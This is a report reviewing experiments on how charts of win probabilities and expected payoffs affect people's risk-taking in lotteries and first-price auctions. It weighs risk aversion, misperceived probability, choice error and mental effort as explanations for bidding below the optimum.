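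Changes in risk-taking can also have very little effect on earnings. For example, a 50% chance of winning 50 cents has an expected payoff of 25 cents. Someone who values this gamble at only 20 cents has a premium of 0.2, well above the medians in the experiment. But if the guaranteed amounts are spread evenly from 0 to 50 cents, this person chooses the option with the lower expected payoff only in the rows between 20 and 25 cents. The average loss is about a quarter of a cent, less than 1% of the best possible average earnings.

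The case against circles and triangles is stronger because people also misread them. In a separate test reported in an earlier version of *Let's Gamble*, 406 people estimated the proportions in the five charts. They were most accurate with icon arrays, followed by pies, bars, triangles and circles. People who overestimated the chances more also tended to gamble more, though the correlation between overestimate and risk premium was moderate (−0.33). Someone who gambles because they misread a 10% chance as 20% has made a mistake by their own standards, even if they enjoy risk.

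In an experiment at the University of Konstanz, 48 people each made 1,056 choices between a safer lottery, with a better chance of winning, and a riskier one, with a larger prize. The chances and the prizes each appeared as either numbers or icon arrays, and every participant saw all four combinations. People chose the riskier lottery most often when the prizes were icons and the chances were numbers.

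They did so whether the riskier lottery had the higher or lower expected payoff, so the graph led them to take more risks without making them better at telling good gambles from bad. Their choices were still worth more on average with graphed prizes (€48.44) than with graphed chances (€46.67). The gain over numbers alone (€47.16) was small enough to be due to chance.

Bolder choices earned people more money because they had been too cautious to begin with. In an earlier experiment in the same series, drawing the prizes as pie charts made people more cautious in the choices where caution cost them money. A second experiment, with icon arrays, found no difference in how often people took the safer lottery. A display that makes people bolder would cost money in a group that already gambles too much, such as the people in *Let's Gamble* who faced a 5% chance of winning.

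## Auction experiments on win probability and expected payoff

In an auction, the chance of winning depends on how others bid, so bidders often have to guess it. In experiments, people tend to bid as if winning mattered more than profit. If they do this because they misjudge their chances, showing them their win probabilities should improve their bids.

### The overbidding puzzle

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, so the winner's profit is the item's value to them minus the bid. Suppose there are two bidders, each with a private value equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If both want to maximize their expected payoff, it is a Nash equilibrium for each to bid half their value, meaning that neither can gain by changing only their own strategy.

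People in experiments usually bid more than the equilibrium amount, a finding that Kayongo and colleagues trace to the economists Cox, Smith and Walker in 1983. In the example, someone with a value of 60 who bids 40 instead of 30 raises their chance of winning from 60% to 80%, but their profit from winning drops from 30 to 20, so their expected payoff falls from 18 to 16. Half of one's own value is still the best bid if the rival also bids too much, at two-thirds of their value, because the chance of winning falls by the same proportion, a quarter, for every bid up to 50.

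In a reverse auction, where sellers compete and the lowest bid wins, sellers bid too low. This is the same mistake buyers make when they bid too high in an ordinary auction, because both leave themselves too little profit if they win.

Rezende lists several proposed explanations. Bidders may be risk averse, enjoy winning, or dislike not knowing the probabilities. They may misjudge their chances. Or they may have too little reason to be careful in the experiments, since bidding 40 instead of 30 in the example lowers the expected payoff by only about 11%. A display of win probabilities should help people who misjudge the chances or dislike not knowing them, but not people who want to win more often.

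Bids alone often can't distinguish risk aversion from distorted perceptions of probability. Suppose a bidder has a value of 60 and the rival's bids are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 60. The bid with the highest expected payoff is 30. A risk-averse bidder with the square-root utility function should bid 40, but so should a risk-neutral bidder who treats each probability as its square, so that 50% seems like 25% and 80% like 64%. Haruvy, Heinrich and Walker (2022), in *Separating probability weighting and risk aversion in first-price auctions*, note that a family of such distortions is indistinguishable from risk aversion in bidding data. To tell them apart, researchers can show bidders their chances of winning or ask bidders what they believe those chances are.

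### Auctions presented as lotteries

When a bidder knows what the item is worth to them and how the rival's bids are distributed, each possible bid is equivalent to a lottery ticket. In the last example, a bid of 30 gives a 50% chance of winning 30, and a bid of 40 gives a 67% chance of winning 20. *Explaining Overbidding in First Price Auctions Using Controlled Lotteries* (Dorsey and Razzolini, 2003) compared people's bids in auctions with their choices in the equivalent lotteries.

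People with high values bid significantly more in the auction than they chose in the lottery, even though both offered the same combinations of chance and payoff. When Dorsey and Razzolini showed bidders their probability of winning, most of this difference disappeared. Risk aversion can't easily explain the difference, because someone equally risk-averse in both settings would choose the same combination in each.

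In both settings, however, people chose higher bids than a risk-neutral person would, at least when their values were in the middle of the range. A display that made auction bids identical to lottery choices would therefore still leave some overbidding. The experiment also doesn't establish that bidders had misjudged their chances. They might have estimated them roughly correctly but disliked being unsure, and the display would have reduced that uncertainty too.

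### Bidders' own estimates of their chances

Armantier and Treich (2009), in *Subjective Probabilities in Games*, asked bidders to estimate their chances of winning. An earlier version, *Overbidding in Independant Private-Values Auctions and Misperception of Probabilities* (2006), describes the experiment in detail. Eighty volunteers at the State University of New York at Stony Brook took part, in sessions of ten people that lasted 15 rounds. In each round, each participant's value for the prize was equally likely to be $0, $2, $4, $6, $8 or $11, and participants bid in whole dollars against one other person. The equilibrium bids for these values are $0, $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5.

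Before learning their value for the round, participants chose a bid for each possible value. They also estimated their chance of winning with each of six bids. Armantier and Treich could calculate the true chances because they had everyone's complete bidding plan. Within each pair, the participant whose estimate was closer to the truth for a randomly selected bid earned $4. Armantier and Treich left the pair's own bids out of the calculation, so participants could not win this reward by changing how they bid.

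In half the sessions, participants learned both bids and their own payoff after each round, but not how accurate their estimates had been. They underestimated their chance of winning at almost every bid. On average, they thought a $3 bid would win 20% of the time and a $5 bid 45%, but the true chances were 47% and 74%. They also bid too much, and their bids were only slightly higher than would have been best if their estimates had been correct.

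Participants underestimated the chance of winning with a $3 bid proportionally more than with a $5 bid, which made the higher bid seem better. Raising the bid from $3 to $5 seemed to more than double the chance of winning, when it actually increased it by a little over half. If participants had halved every probability instead, the best bid would have stayed the same.

Underestimating the chance of winning was enough to change which bid looked best to someone with a value of $6. Based on participants' estimates, a $3 bid was worth about 59 cents on average and a $4 bid about 65 cents, but they were actually worth about $1.42 and $1.21. The $4 figures assume that the chance of winning with $4 is midway between the chances for $3 and $5, both in reality and in participants' estimates.

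In the other sessions, participants also saw their estimates graphed and tabulated against the true chances after each round. This was in effect an allocation-rule display for the round just finished. The table compares the two kinds of session over the last three rounds.

| Last three rounds | Without feedback on estimates | With feedback on estimates | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids of exactly $3 with a value of $6 | 13% | 88% | 100% |
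| Average bid with a value of $11 | $6.57 | $5.29 | $5 |
| Full set of equilibrium bids | 4% | 42% | 100% |
| Auction earnings, at the rate for a full session | $10.25 | $14.06 | $14.25 |

Participants corrected their estimates before their bids. Their estimates rose by about 21% after the first five rounds and by another 6% in the last five, while their bids fell by about 9% and then another 7%. One would expect this order if the mistaken estimates had caused the high bids. When Armantier and Treich accounted for people's stated beliefs and for differences between people, their estimate of average risk aversion fell from 0.6 to 0.2.

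The increase in earnings overstates what a single bidder would gain from the display. Everyone in a session received the same feedback, so winners paid less partly because their rivals had also lowered their bids. A bidder whose rivals lacked the display would still face high bids. All participants also had to estimate their chances of winning in every round and could earn money for accuracy, so they had more reason to study the graph than most bidders would.

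### Displayed chances without feedback

Ratan (2015), in *Does displaying probabilities affect bidding in first-price auctions?*, found that displaying win probabilities had no significant effect. Unlike Armantier and Treich, Ratan did not show any participants the results of earlier auctions. Kayongo and colleagues take this as evidence that displayed probabilities help only when bidders also get informative feedback.

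The lack of feedback may explain the difference, but Ratan withheld the results from every group, so the experiment doesn't compare displays with and without feedback. A non-significant result is also compatible with a modest benefit. Feedback might help people learn to trust the displayed chances by letting them compare those chances with their own wins and losses. Or it might cause some of the overbidding, because someone who narrowly loses can see that a slightly higher bid would have been profitable. A display would then have more overbidding to correct when people learn the results.

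In Armantier and Treich's experiment, participants in both kinds of session learned the bids and their payoffs, but those who weren't also shown their true chances of winning kept bidding too much for 15 rounds. Comparing their estimates with the true chances seems to have helped the others. With only one auction result per round, participants would have taken a long time to discover that a bid they expected to win 20% of the time actually won 47%.

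Some people have bid well without any feedback. In *Likelihood of winning and overbidding in first price auctions I*, Crosetto, Filippin and Katusčák (2015) had 174 people in Jena, Germany, each make one bid against a computer whose bids were equally likely to fall anywhere from zero to a stated maximum. Participants first had to answer 15 questions about the rules correctly. They could then try out bids on a screen that showed the payoff from winning, the payoff from losing and a picture of the win probability for each one.

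The best bid was always half the bidder's value, and a bid that is a fraction x of the value earns a share 4x(1 − x) of the optimal payoff. The reported averages and standard deviations are therefore enough to calculate the average share that participants earned.

| Bidder's value | Computer's highest possible bid | Average bid as a share of value | Implied share of optimal payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
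| 60 | 60 | 51.4% | 92% |
| 100 | 100 | 51.5% | 94% |
| 60 | 100 | 58.6% | 87% |

With this payoff formula, someone who picked a bid at random between zero and their value would earn 67% of the maximum expected payoff on average. When the computer's maximum equalled the bidder's value, participants hardly overbid on average. But every participant saw the probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether this was due to the display, the simple opponent or the 15 questions.

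People whose value was 60 bid significantly more when the computer's maximum bid was 100 than when it was 60. Raising the maximum from 60 to 100 reduces the win probability of every profitable bid by 40%, so the best bid stays at 30. Crosetto and colleagues suggest that people who feel they are at a disadvantage become pessimistic about all their chances. At the end of the experiment, participants who faced the higher maximum also reported lower perceived chances of winning with a given bid than the other group did. So people can apparently act as if their chance of winning is lower than the probability shown on the screen.

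The computer's maximum also influenced bids in the experiment by Haruvy and colleagues. They had 208 people bid for items worth between 226 and 500 to them, once against a computer that bid between 100 and 300, and once against one with a maximum of 400 or 500. Participants knew the computer's range but received no feedback until the end. A risk-neutral bidder should bid halfway between 100 and the item's value in both auctions. Risk-averse bidders would depart from this in one recognisable way, and bidders who overweight small chances and underweight large ones would depart from it in another.

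Haruvy and colleagues allowed each person up to two exceptions in six pairs of bids, but 102 of the 208 people still fitted neither pattern and did not bid the same in both auctions. Many of the bids that contradicted both theories were below 300 when the maximum was lower and rose when the maximum rose. Haruvy and colleagues suggest that the lower maximum may have served as an anchor, a number that pulled bids towards it. If so, the range of an allocation-rule chart could influence bids even when it does not affect the best bid.

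### Three displays of the same auctions

Kayongo and colleagues tested whether bidders do better when the display shows expected payoffs instead of win probabilities. In an ordinary first-price auction, bidders must consider what rivals' values might be, predict how rivals will bid, work out their own chance of winning, and decide which bid is best. In this experiment, the computer rival drew its bids at random from a normal distribution and the allocation-rule display showed the resulting win probabilities, so participants only had to find the best bid.

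The researchers recruited 704 people through the online platform Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of the three displays. Every participant was a seller with a cost of 85 auction coins. They went through a short tutorial and four practice tasks. Those shown the allocation rule practised judging probabilities, and the others practised estimating payoffs. Everyone then bid in 20 auctions, in two blocks of ten, with ten different distributions for the rival's bids. The median participant finished in about 13 minutes.

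In one block, participants learned after each auction whether they had won and what they had earned. In the other, they also saw an inferred cost, which is the cost at which their bid would have been best. The order of the blocks was random. In the running example, a bid of 100 would be best for a seller with a cost of about 65, so a seller whose real cost is 85 could tell that the bid was too low.

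Kayongo and colleagues set the bonus so that a bidder who used the display perfectly would earn 35% more than an ideal bidder who knew how the rival's distributions varied but had no display. This incentive was much stronger than the one in the car-park example, where perfect use of the forecast raised pay by 2.5%.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that the utility curves and the heatmap would lead to better bids than the allocation rule. They expected the heatmap to do better than the curves because its reference points are closer to the seller's cost, and the inferred cost to help people correct their bids.

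### Better bids with displays of payoffs

Only the first prediction held. Kayongo and colleagues scored each bid by its share of the optimal payoff and estimated averages with a statistical model that allowed for practice and for differences between people. Participants with utility curves earned about 62% of the optimal payoff (95% interval 60% to 65%), and those with the heatmap earned about 64%. Both groups did significantly better than participants with the allocation rule. Kayongo and colleagues plot the average for the allocation rule but do not state the number.

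The finer grid didn't help much, and the heatmap's advantage over the utility curves was not statistically significant. The researchers chose a sample size that would give them an 80% chance of detecting a 3% difference between displays, so they could easily have missed a real difference of about 2 percentage points.

In the running example, a seller who bids 94 gets about 62% of the maximum expected payoff. This bid wins about 95% of the time but earns a profit of only 9. The participants' average covers many bids and distributions, so they did not necessarily all bid this way. But they bid too low in about 80% of the auctions, and some said they did so deliberately to win more often.

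Showing the inferred cost made no reliable difference with any display. Kayongo and colleagues suggest that the displays already included the same information. That is plausible for the utility curves and the heatmap, but less so for the allocation rule, which shows no payoffs. People may also not have known how to use the number. A seller who bids 100 and sees an inferred cost of 65 might think the bid should be 20 higher, but a bid of 120 earns only about 40% of the maximum. The right correction is about 5. The next auction also usually has a different distribution, so the seller can't simply reuse a corrected bid.

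Every participant saw one of the three displays, so the experiment ranks the displays but doesn't measure how much people gain from having one. Utility curves may have improved bidding compared with no display, or the allocation rule may have made it worse, and the results are consistent with either. A group without a display would have needed some other description of the rival, such as a mean and a standard deviation, and the measured gain would have depended on that description.

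Kayongo and colleagues excluded bids that could only lose money, about 10% of the total, and participants who consistently bid below cost. They took such bids as a sign that the participant had misunderstood the auction. A good display might prevent some of these misunderstandings, and the exclusion would hide that benefit. If the displays led to different numbers of loss-making bids, the exclusion could also distort the comparison between them. The reported averages are higher than they would be with every bid included. Counting the excluded 10% as earning nothing would lower an average of 62% to about 56%, and the actual average would be lower still because those bids had negative expected payoffs.

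Crosetto and colleagues' participants earned a larger share of the optimum, although their screen displayed win probabilities and the payoff from winning, not expected payoffs. Their task was easier in several ways. The payoff curve was somewhat more forgiving, the best bid was a simple fraction of their value, and the software calculated the payoff from winning for each bid they tried. They also had to show that they understood the rules. An allocation rule combined with these aids might work better than the plain curve that Kayongo and colleagues tested, but no experiment described here compares the two directly.

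### Bids that hardly responded to the display

Kayongo and colleagues also compared participants with the ideal bidders in Wu and colleagues' framework. On average, participants in all three groups scored below the rational baseline, so they would have earned more by ignoring the display and always making one well-chosen bid.

The pay rule gives a rough measure of how good that fixed bid was. If the bonus was proportional to expected payoff, with no fixed part, an ideal bidder without the display would earn 1 ÷ 1.35, or about 74%, of the optimum. Participants with the better displays achieved only 62% to 64%. The comparison is approximate, because an average of shares across auctions can differ from a share of total earnings.

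The calibrated score, which reflects how much useful information the bids contained, was barely above the baseline for every display. People bid close to their cost of 85 and hardly changed their bids when the rival's distribution changed.

The earlier example, in which the rival's mean bid is either 100 or 120, shows how this leads to low scores. A seller who uses the display perfectly averages 14.4 per auction, and one who makes the best fixed bid averages 12.6, but one who always bids 94 averages only 7.7. Because this last seller bids the same in both cases, the bid contains no information about the rival's mean, and the calibrated score equals the baseline of 12.6. Belief loss is therefore 100% of the value of information, and optimisation loss, from choosing such a low fixed bid, is about 2.7 times that value.

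If the bids hardly responded to any of the displays, the utility curves and the heatmap probably helped mainly by raising bids overall. In the two-rival example, a seller who always bids 98 instead of 94 raises their average payoff from 7.7 to 10.2 without distinguishing the rivals any better. A chart that shows the payoff still rising at bids well above the seller's cost could encourage this even if the seller reads it only roughly.

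Participants saw the ten distributions one at a time, so they could not have worked out the best fixed bid at the start. But each display contained enough information to find a good bid for the current auction.

A low calibrated score also doesn't prove that people misunderstood the display, because someone who reads every chart correctly but always makes the same low bid also gets a low score. Some participants with utility curves or heatmaps said they had recognised the best bid and chosen a lower one. Kayongo and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether people bid low because they misunderstand the display or because they prefer to be sure of winning.

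Participants may also have doubted the display. Kayongo and colleagues presented it as a prediction based on the computer's past bids, although it described the distribution exactly. A cautious seller might have bid lower to allow for error.

An auction organiser would have trouble inferring sellers' costs from bids like these. In the running example, the seller's cost is 85, but the bid of 94 would be best for a seller with a cost of about 9. An organiser who assumed that sellers bid optimally would therefore underestimate this seller's cost by about 76 coins.

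The participants were novices, and Kayongo and colleagues acknowledge that the small bonuses may not have motivated them enough, despite the 35% difference. They suggest the allocation rule might work better for experienced bidders, who could find the best bid themselves and would see the win probabilities directly, but recruiting enough of them for a large experiment would be difficult.

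## Why people pass over the best option when it is shown

A seller might be shown a chart where expected payoff peaks at a bid of 105 and still bid 94. The seller may want something besides expected payoff, such as a better chance of making the sale. They may misunderstand the chart or the auction, or understand both but choose carelessly. A clearer chart could help a seller who misread the first one, but not a seller who read it correctly and prefers a better chance of making the sale.

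In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) call a choice improvable if someone with the same information and goals, but a perfect ability to find the best option, would choose differently. They doubt that anyone could prove a person's goals wrong if that person understands all the consequences. Researchers therefore look for signs of misunderstanding or error, and may be tempted to treat choices without those signs as preferences.

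### Training without chance

Kayongo and colleagues ran their second experiment with 240 people from Prolific. As before, each participant had a cost of 85 and bid in 20 auctions. In the first ten, each bid earned a fixed amount, so participants could check the chart against their earnings. In the running example, a bid of 105 would pay 13.8 every time, instead of 20 in 69% of auctions and nothing in the rest. In the last ten auctions, earnings depended on chance again.

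The researchers randomly assigned participants to three kinds of training. One group saw a single payoff curve for their own cost, so the peak marked the best bid. Another group saw the three utility curves from the first experiment, for costs of 50, 75 and 100. A combined group saw their own curve for five auctions and the three curves for the next five. When the auctions involved chance again, everyone saw the three curves.

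If people had bid low in the first experiment because they couldn't read the curves, training should have helped them in the later auctions too. If they bid low to be sure of winning, the benefit should have disappeared when the outcome depended on chance again. The table gives the average share of the optimal payoff, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Training | Own curve, no chance | Three curves, no chance | Three curves, with chance |
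|---|---|---|---|
| Own curve only | 69% (66–72) | – | 60% (57–64) |
| Own curve, then three curves | 56% (52–60) | 71% (67–74) | 60% (57–64) |
| Three curves only | – | 58% (54–62) | 56% (53–60) |
| None (first experiment) | – | – | 62% (60–65) |

When outcomes depended on chance, none of the trained groups did better than the untrained participants in the first experiment. Kayongo and colleagues infer that people have an implicit preference for guaranteed wins. In the published version of the paper, they also mention two other possible explanations: limited attention and difficulty applying what people had learned when chance was not involved.

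### What changed when chance returned

The group that trained only on their own curve fell from 69% to 60%, but their display changed at the same time, so the return of chance may not have caused the drop. The other two groups are a better test because they saw the same three curves just before and after chance returned. The combined group fell from 71% to 60%, as we would expect if people prefer certain wins. The group that saw only the three curves went from 58% to 56%, a change well within the margin of error.

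Even the combined group's fall has other possible explanations. Participants learned exactly what each bid was worth in the auctions without chance, but with chance, a seller who bids 105 receives either 20 or nothing, and might lower the next bid after an unlucky loss. The auctions with chance also always came second, so tiredness could have contributed. A stronger test would show people their own curve throughout and randomise whether the auctions with chance came first or second.

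The scores from the task without chance are harder to reconcile with a preference for winning. Participants who saw their own curve only had to find its peak and enter the matching bid. Their payment was certain whatever they bid, so risk aversion can't explain why they still averaged only 69% of the optimum. Kayongo and colleagues suggest inattention or mistaken ideas about how the auction worked. Some participants may not have realised that the payoffs were fixed and may have kept bidding low to win.

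The group that trained only on their own curve averaged 69%, but they probably improved a lot during training. The combined group had the same display and payoffs in their first five auctions, and earned 56%. If the own-curve group started equally badly, they must have averaged about 82% in their last five training auctions. People may have needed several attempts to work out what the curve was for.

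In the combined group, participants with the three curves fell 29 points short of the optimum before chance returned and 40 points short afterwards. The group that saw only the three curves fell 42 points short before and 44 afterwards. By this rough estimate, chance accounts for about a quarter of the final shortfall in the combined group and about a twentieth in the other.

An earlier experiment casts doubt on one kind of misunderstanding as an explanation. In *Separating Bayesian Updating from Non-Probabilistic Reasoning*, Levin, Peck and Ivanov (2015) gave people card puzzles before they bid in auctions. In one puzzle, a deck contains a card that is black on both sides and one that is black on one side and white on the other. The experimenter draws a card at random and shows a random side, which is black. The chance that the other side is also black is two-thirds, but most participants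 said one half.

People who did worse on the puzzles overbid more when the item had the same unknown value for everyone. Puzzle scores did not predict bids when bidders knew what the item was worth to them, just as the seller in the example knows their cost. So poor reasoning about probability may not be the main cause of low bids in the seller's auction. However, the puzzles didn't test whether people could find the best bid, and the bidders had no chart.

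### How much risk aversion could explain

The seller in the running example can show how strong risk aversion would have to be to produce such low scores. With the utility function introduced earlier, in which r measures risk aversion, the best bid satisfies

bid − cost = (1 − r) × win probability ÷ rate at which the win probability falls as the bid rises

For each value of r, the last column of the table shows the guaranteed amount that a person with this utility function would value as much as an even chance of $1,000 or nothing.

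| r | Best bid | Win probability | Share of maximum expected payoff | Guaranteed equivalent of the $1,000 gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 104.9 | 69% | 100% | $500 |
| 0.3 | 102.7 | 77% | 98% | $371 |
| 0.5 | 100.8 | 82% | 94% | $250 |
| 0.7 | 98.2 | 88% | 84% | $99 |
| 0.9 | 93.8 | 95% | 60% | $1 |

Sellers with r in the typical range, 0.3 to 0.7, still earn at least 84% of the maximum. For the share to fall to about 62%, r would have to be close to 0.9. Someone that cautious would choose $1 over an even chance of winning $1,000, at least if the same utility function applied to both choices.

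These figures illustrate the size of the effect and are not estimates from the study, which averaged over ten distributions and hundreds of people. They suggest that ordinary risk aversion could explain some of the low bidding but not most of the lost payoff.

Enjoyment of winning does not easily explain the gap either. If the seller values winning at a fixed number of coins on top of the profit, the best bid is the same as if the cost were lower by that number. For 94 to be the best bid, winning itself would have to be worth about 76 coins, nearly four times the profit from winning with a bid of 105.

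### Choosing with error

Economists often represent careless or imprecise choice with a quantal response model, in which people choose better options more often than worse ones but do not always choose the best. Levin and colleagues describe it as a model of players who have correct beliefs about one another but "tremble" when they act. Kayongo and colleagues use the version

probability of choosing a bid = e^(λ × payoff of that bid) ÷ sum of e^(λ × payoff) over all possible bids

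where λ measures precision. If λ is zero, the person picks bids at random. As λ grows, the person becomes more and more likely to choose the best bid. Mistakes that cost little are common and expensive ones are rare.

Suppose the seller can choose only among the six bids in the table at the start of the report. The next table gives the predicted choices for a seller who is indifferent to risk, with λ = 0.5, and for a risk-averse seller with r = 0.7 and λ = 1. The values of λ are arbitrary.

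| Bid | Expected payoff | Chosen by a risk-neutral seller | Chosen by a risk-averse seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4.9 | 0.5% | 12% |
| 95 | 9.3 | 5% | 30% |
| 100 | 12.6 | 24% | 34% |
| 105 | 13.8 | 44% | 18% |
| 110 | 12.5 | 23% | 5% |
| 115 | 9.3 | 4% | 1% |

The risk-neutral seller bids below 105 about 29% of the time and above it about 27% of the time. Kayongo and colleagues' participants bid too low in about 80% of auctions, so errors in both directions can't be the whole explanation. The risk-averse seller bids below 105 about 76% of the time, which is much closer to the participants' rate.

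The difference matters to an auction organiser who wants to estimate sellers' costs from their bids. In the earlier example, an organiser who assumes perfect, risk-neutral bidding infers a cost of about 9 from a bid of 94, a margin of 85. An organiser who assumes r = 0.7 expects a margin only 0.3 times as large and infers a cost of 68, which reduces the error in the cost estimate from 76 to 17.

Kayongo and colleagues found a similar improvement in their data. Inferring costs with the quantal response model gave smaller errors than assuming perfect bidding, but the estimates were still too low. Adding risk aversion, with the same r for everyone, cut the mean squared error to roughly a tenth of its value under perfect bidding. Because the errors are squared, the typical error fell to about a third. The inferred costs were still somewhat too low. They were most accurate for the utility curves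 and the heatmap, which also led to better bids.

The improvement doesn't show that participants were risk averse. In the formula, r shrinks the margin the organiser expects, so any habit that keeps bids close to cost can look like risk aversion. A seller who always adds nine coins to their cost without looking at the chart would appear to have an r of about 0.9 in the running example. Kayongo and colleagues take no position on whether the models describe how people think. They suggest that a model with a fixed markup might fit better, since bids hardly responded to the displays.

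The auctions that Haruvy and colleagues studied also suggest that people follow rules the standard models leave out. Neither risk aversion nor the usual distortion of probabilities fitted the bids of 102 bidders. Yet 80 of them never lowered their bid as the item's value to them rose, a pattern too orderly to be random.

### Gamblers who knew about expected value

Lichtenstein, Slovic and Zink (1969), in *Effect of instruction in expected value on optimality of gambling decisions*, found that teaching people about expected value did little to change their bets, so not knowing how to compare gambles probably isn't the main reason people pass over the best option. Montgomery and Adelbratt (1982), in *Gambling decisions and information about expected value*, told people the expected values and found that many still disregarded them when a gamble would be played only once.

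In *A Hierarchic Random Utility Model for Wagers*, Gurney (1972) found a modest effect of teaching. Each of 104 students at Michigan State University made 100 choices among three wagers, and one of those choices, picked at random, determined the student's pay. In one set, the first wager gave an even chance of 4 or 90 points (an average of 47), the second gave an even chance of 44 or 78 (an average of 61), and the third gave an equal chance of all four prizes (an average of 54).

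Half the students first heard a taped lecture that explained how to calculate each wager's average winnings, or expected value, and said using the method was optional. Gurney then estimated from each student's choices how often they picked the wager with the highest expected value because they were following that rule. Students who had heard the lecture used the rule more, but the difference was significant only at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

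The wagers themselves had clearer effects. Students used the rule more when the expected values were far apart, as a quantal response model predicts, and when the best wager was also low-risk, as expected if they were risk-averse. Gurney concluded that arithmetic mistakes could not explain the results. The students therefore seem to have chosen with some error and to have cared about risk, even though they knew the method.

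### The dispute over error and preference

Economists disagree about whether departures from expected payoff usually reflect what people want. In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) argues that many are mistakes. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes, such as 90 containing $25 and ten containing nothing. In the lottery version, the experimenter opened one box at random and paid its contents. In the "mirror" version, the experimenter paid the average of all the boxes, so this example would pay $22.50 for certain.

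That mirror pays $22.50 with no risk, so anyone who values it at less is making a mistake. Yet participants undervalued and overvalued mirrors in much the same way as lotteries, and those who misjudged mirrors more also misjudged lotteries more. Oprea concludes that people misjudge lotteries largely because lotteries are hard to evaluate, not because they are risky.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and attributed the original pattern to a confusing design. They found that 75% of participants made errors on the comprehension questions. The other 25% mostly valued the mirrors correctly but still valued lotteries differently from their expected payoffs. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, responds that the result for mirrors depends on using the median. Among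 participants who made no errors, the mean valuations of mirrors still show the original pattern.

In the main experiment by Bernheim and colleagues, 999 people chose between options such as a certain payment and a chance of winning $30. The certain payment was equally often $1 more and $1 less than the gamble's average payoff, so someone indifferent to risk would take it half the time. Some participants had to fill in a table of the possible payments and their chances before each choice. Misreading the gamble doesn't explain their caution, because they took the certain payment 75% of the time when they had filled in the table correctly and 67% of the time when they had not.

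The researchers also offered versions without risk, in which one option was a fixed payment and the other was a payment participants had to calculate. Participants who mistakenly thought these versions involved risk chose the fixed payment 71% of the time, while the others chose it 53% of the time. In a later experiment that presented the options almost as Oprea had, people who made no comprehension errors chose the fixed payment 81% of the time when the alternative was risky and 49% of the time when it was not.

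This is good evidence that many people who understand a small gamble still prefer to avoid it, but it doesn't show that all of their caution is deliberate. In the versions without risk, about a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had filled in the table correctly. Those people tended to avoid the option that required a calculation, perhaps because they didn't trust their arithmetic. A seller who doubts their reading of the payoff curve might bid low for a similar reason.

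Whether passing over the best option is an error also depends on what counts as a preference. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) proposes that people rank lotteries by expected utility, adjusted for how complex each lottery seems. Someone who dislikes complexity will accept a simpler lottery with somewhat lower expected utility. In Oprea's account, complexity causes mistakes, but in this theory the dislike of complexity is part of what the person wants. Researchers may not be able to tell from choices alone which description is right.

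### One gamble or many

A person who understands expected payoff can still have good reason not to maximise it in a single gamble. Expected payoff is an average over many plays, and someone who plays once may get a result far from it. A seller who must sell today to pay the rent could sensibly bid 94, which fails to win 5% of the time, instead of 105, which fails 31% of the time.

The argument weakens when the stakes are small and the choice comes up often. In one auction, a seller who bids 105 has a 69% chance of earning more than one who bids 94, and a 25% chance of earning less. Over 20 auctions, the seller who bids 105 each time has a better than 99% chance of earning more in total. Kayongo and colleagues' participants bid in 20 auctions for small bonuses, so if the bonus depended on their total earnings, they had little reason to guard against losing any single auction.

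People often fail to take this wider view. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* gives the example of an extended warranty, which can seem attractive to someone thinking about a single device. Considering all their appliances makes it easier to see that the warranties will probably cost more than the repairs. Webb and Shu (2017), in *Is broad bracketing always better?*, found that people made better choices about repeated gambles when they considered the gambles as a set. This was also true of gambles that lose money on average, so the wider view did more than make people willing to take risks.

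## The effort of using a display and the reward for it

A seller who understands the chart and wants the highest expected payoff may still decide that searching for the best bid isn't worth the effort. The decision researchers John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson developed this idea into an effort–accuracy account of choice, in which people choose among decision strategies by weighing how good the result is likely to be against how much mental work each strategy takes. If this account is right, people will use a display only when they expect it to improve their choice enough to justify the effort of reading it.

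### Counting the steps in a choice

Treating every poor choice as a sign of saved effort is circular, so researchers need a separate measure of effort. *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice* (Bettman, Johnson and Payne, 1988) divides each strategy into elementary steps, such as reading a number, multiplying, comparing two values or eliminating an option. In one of its examples, an employer chooses among three job candidates rated on several qualities. Each quality has a weight for its importance and a cut-off for the lowest acceptable rating.

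| | Leadership | Motivation | Creativity | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Cut-off | 7 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Candidate A | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Candidate B | 7 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Candidate C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

An employer who uses weighted adding multiplies each rating by its weight and adds up the results. This takes 47 steps (24 readings, 12 multiplications, 9 additions and 2 comparisons) and gives A 112 points, B 93 and C 67.

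Another strategy, elimination by aspects, needs no arithmetic. The employer starts with the most important quality, experience, and drops every candidate below the cut-off, then does the same with the next most important quality, and so on until one candidate remains. This takes 19 readings, 13 comparisons and 4 eliminations, or 36 steps. But it selects B, because A's leadership rating is one point below the cut-off.

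Bettman and colleagues tested whether such counts predict real effort. They trained seven adults in six strategies and had them make 20 decisions with each. The computer hid every number until the participant pointed at it, and revealed the numbers only in the order the strategy required, so the researchers could predict the steps. Average decision time rose from 17 seconds with two options to 58 seconds with six, and participants' ratings of their own effort more than doubled. A weighted count, which allows some steps to be harder than others, predicted both decision time and rated effort well. The experiment supports the weighted count as a measure of effort, but it doesn't show how people choose a strategy, because the researchers told participants which one to use.

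### Two strategies for the seller

The same method works for the auction. Suppose a seller with a cost of 85 sees the allocation rule and considers only the six bids in the table at the start of the report. Working out the payoffs of these bids takes a total of 18 readings, subtractions and multiplications, and finding the largest payoff takes five comparisons, for 23 steps in all.

A much shorter strategy is to choose the highest bid that wins at least 90% of the time. Starting from a bid of 90, the seller reads three probabilities and compares each with 90%. A bid of 100 wins less than 90% of the time, so the seller bids 95.

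| Strategy | Steps | Bid | Share of maximum expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate the payoff of all six bids | 23 | 105 | 100% |
| Highest bid that wins at least 90% of the time | 6 | 95 | 67% |
| Add 10 to the cost, without a display | 1 | 95 | 67% |
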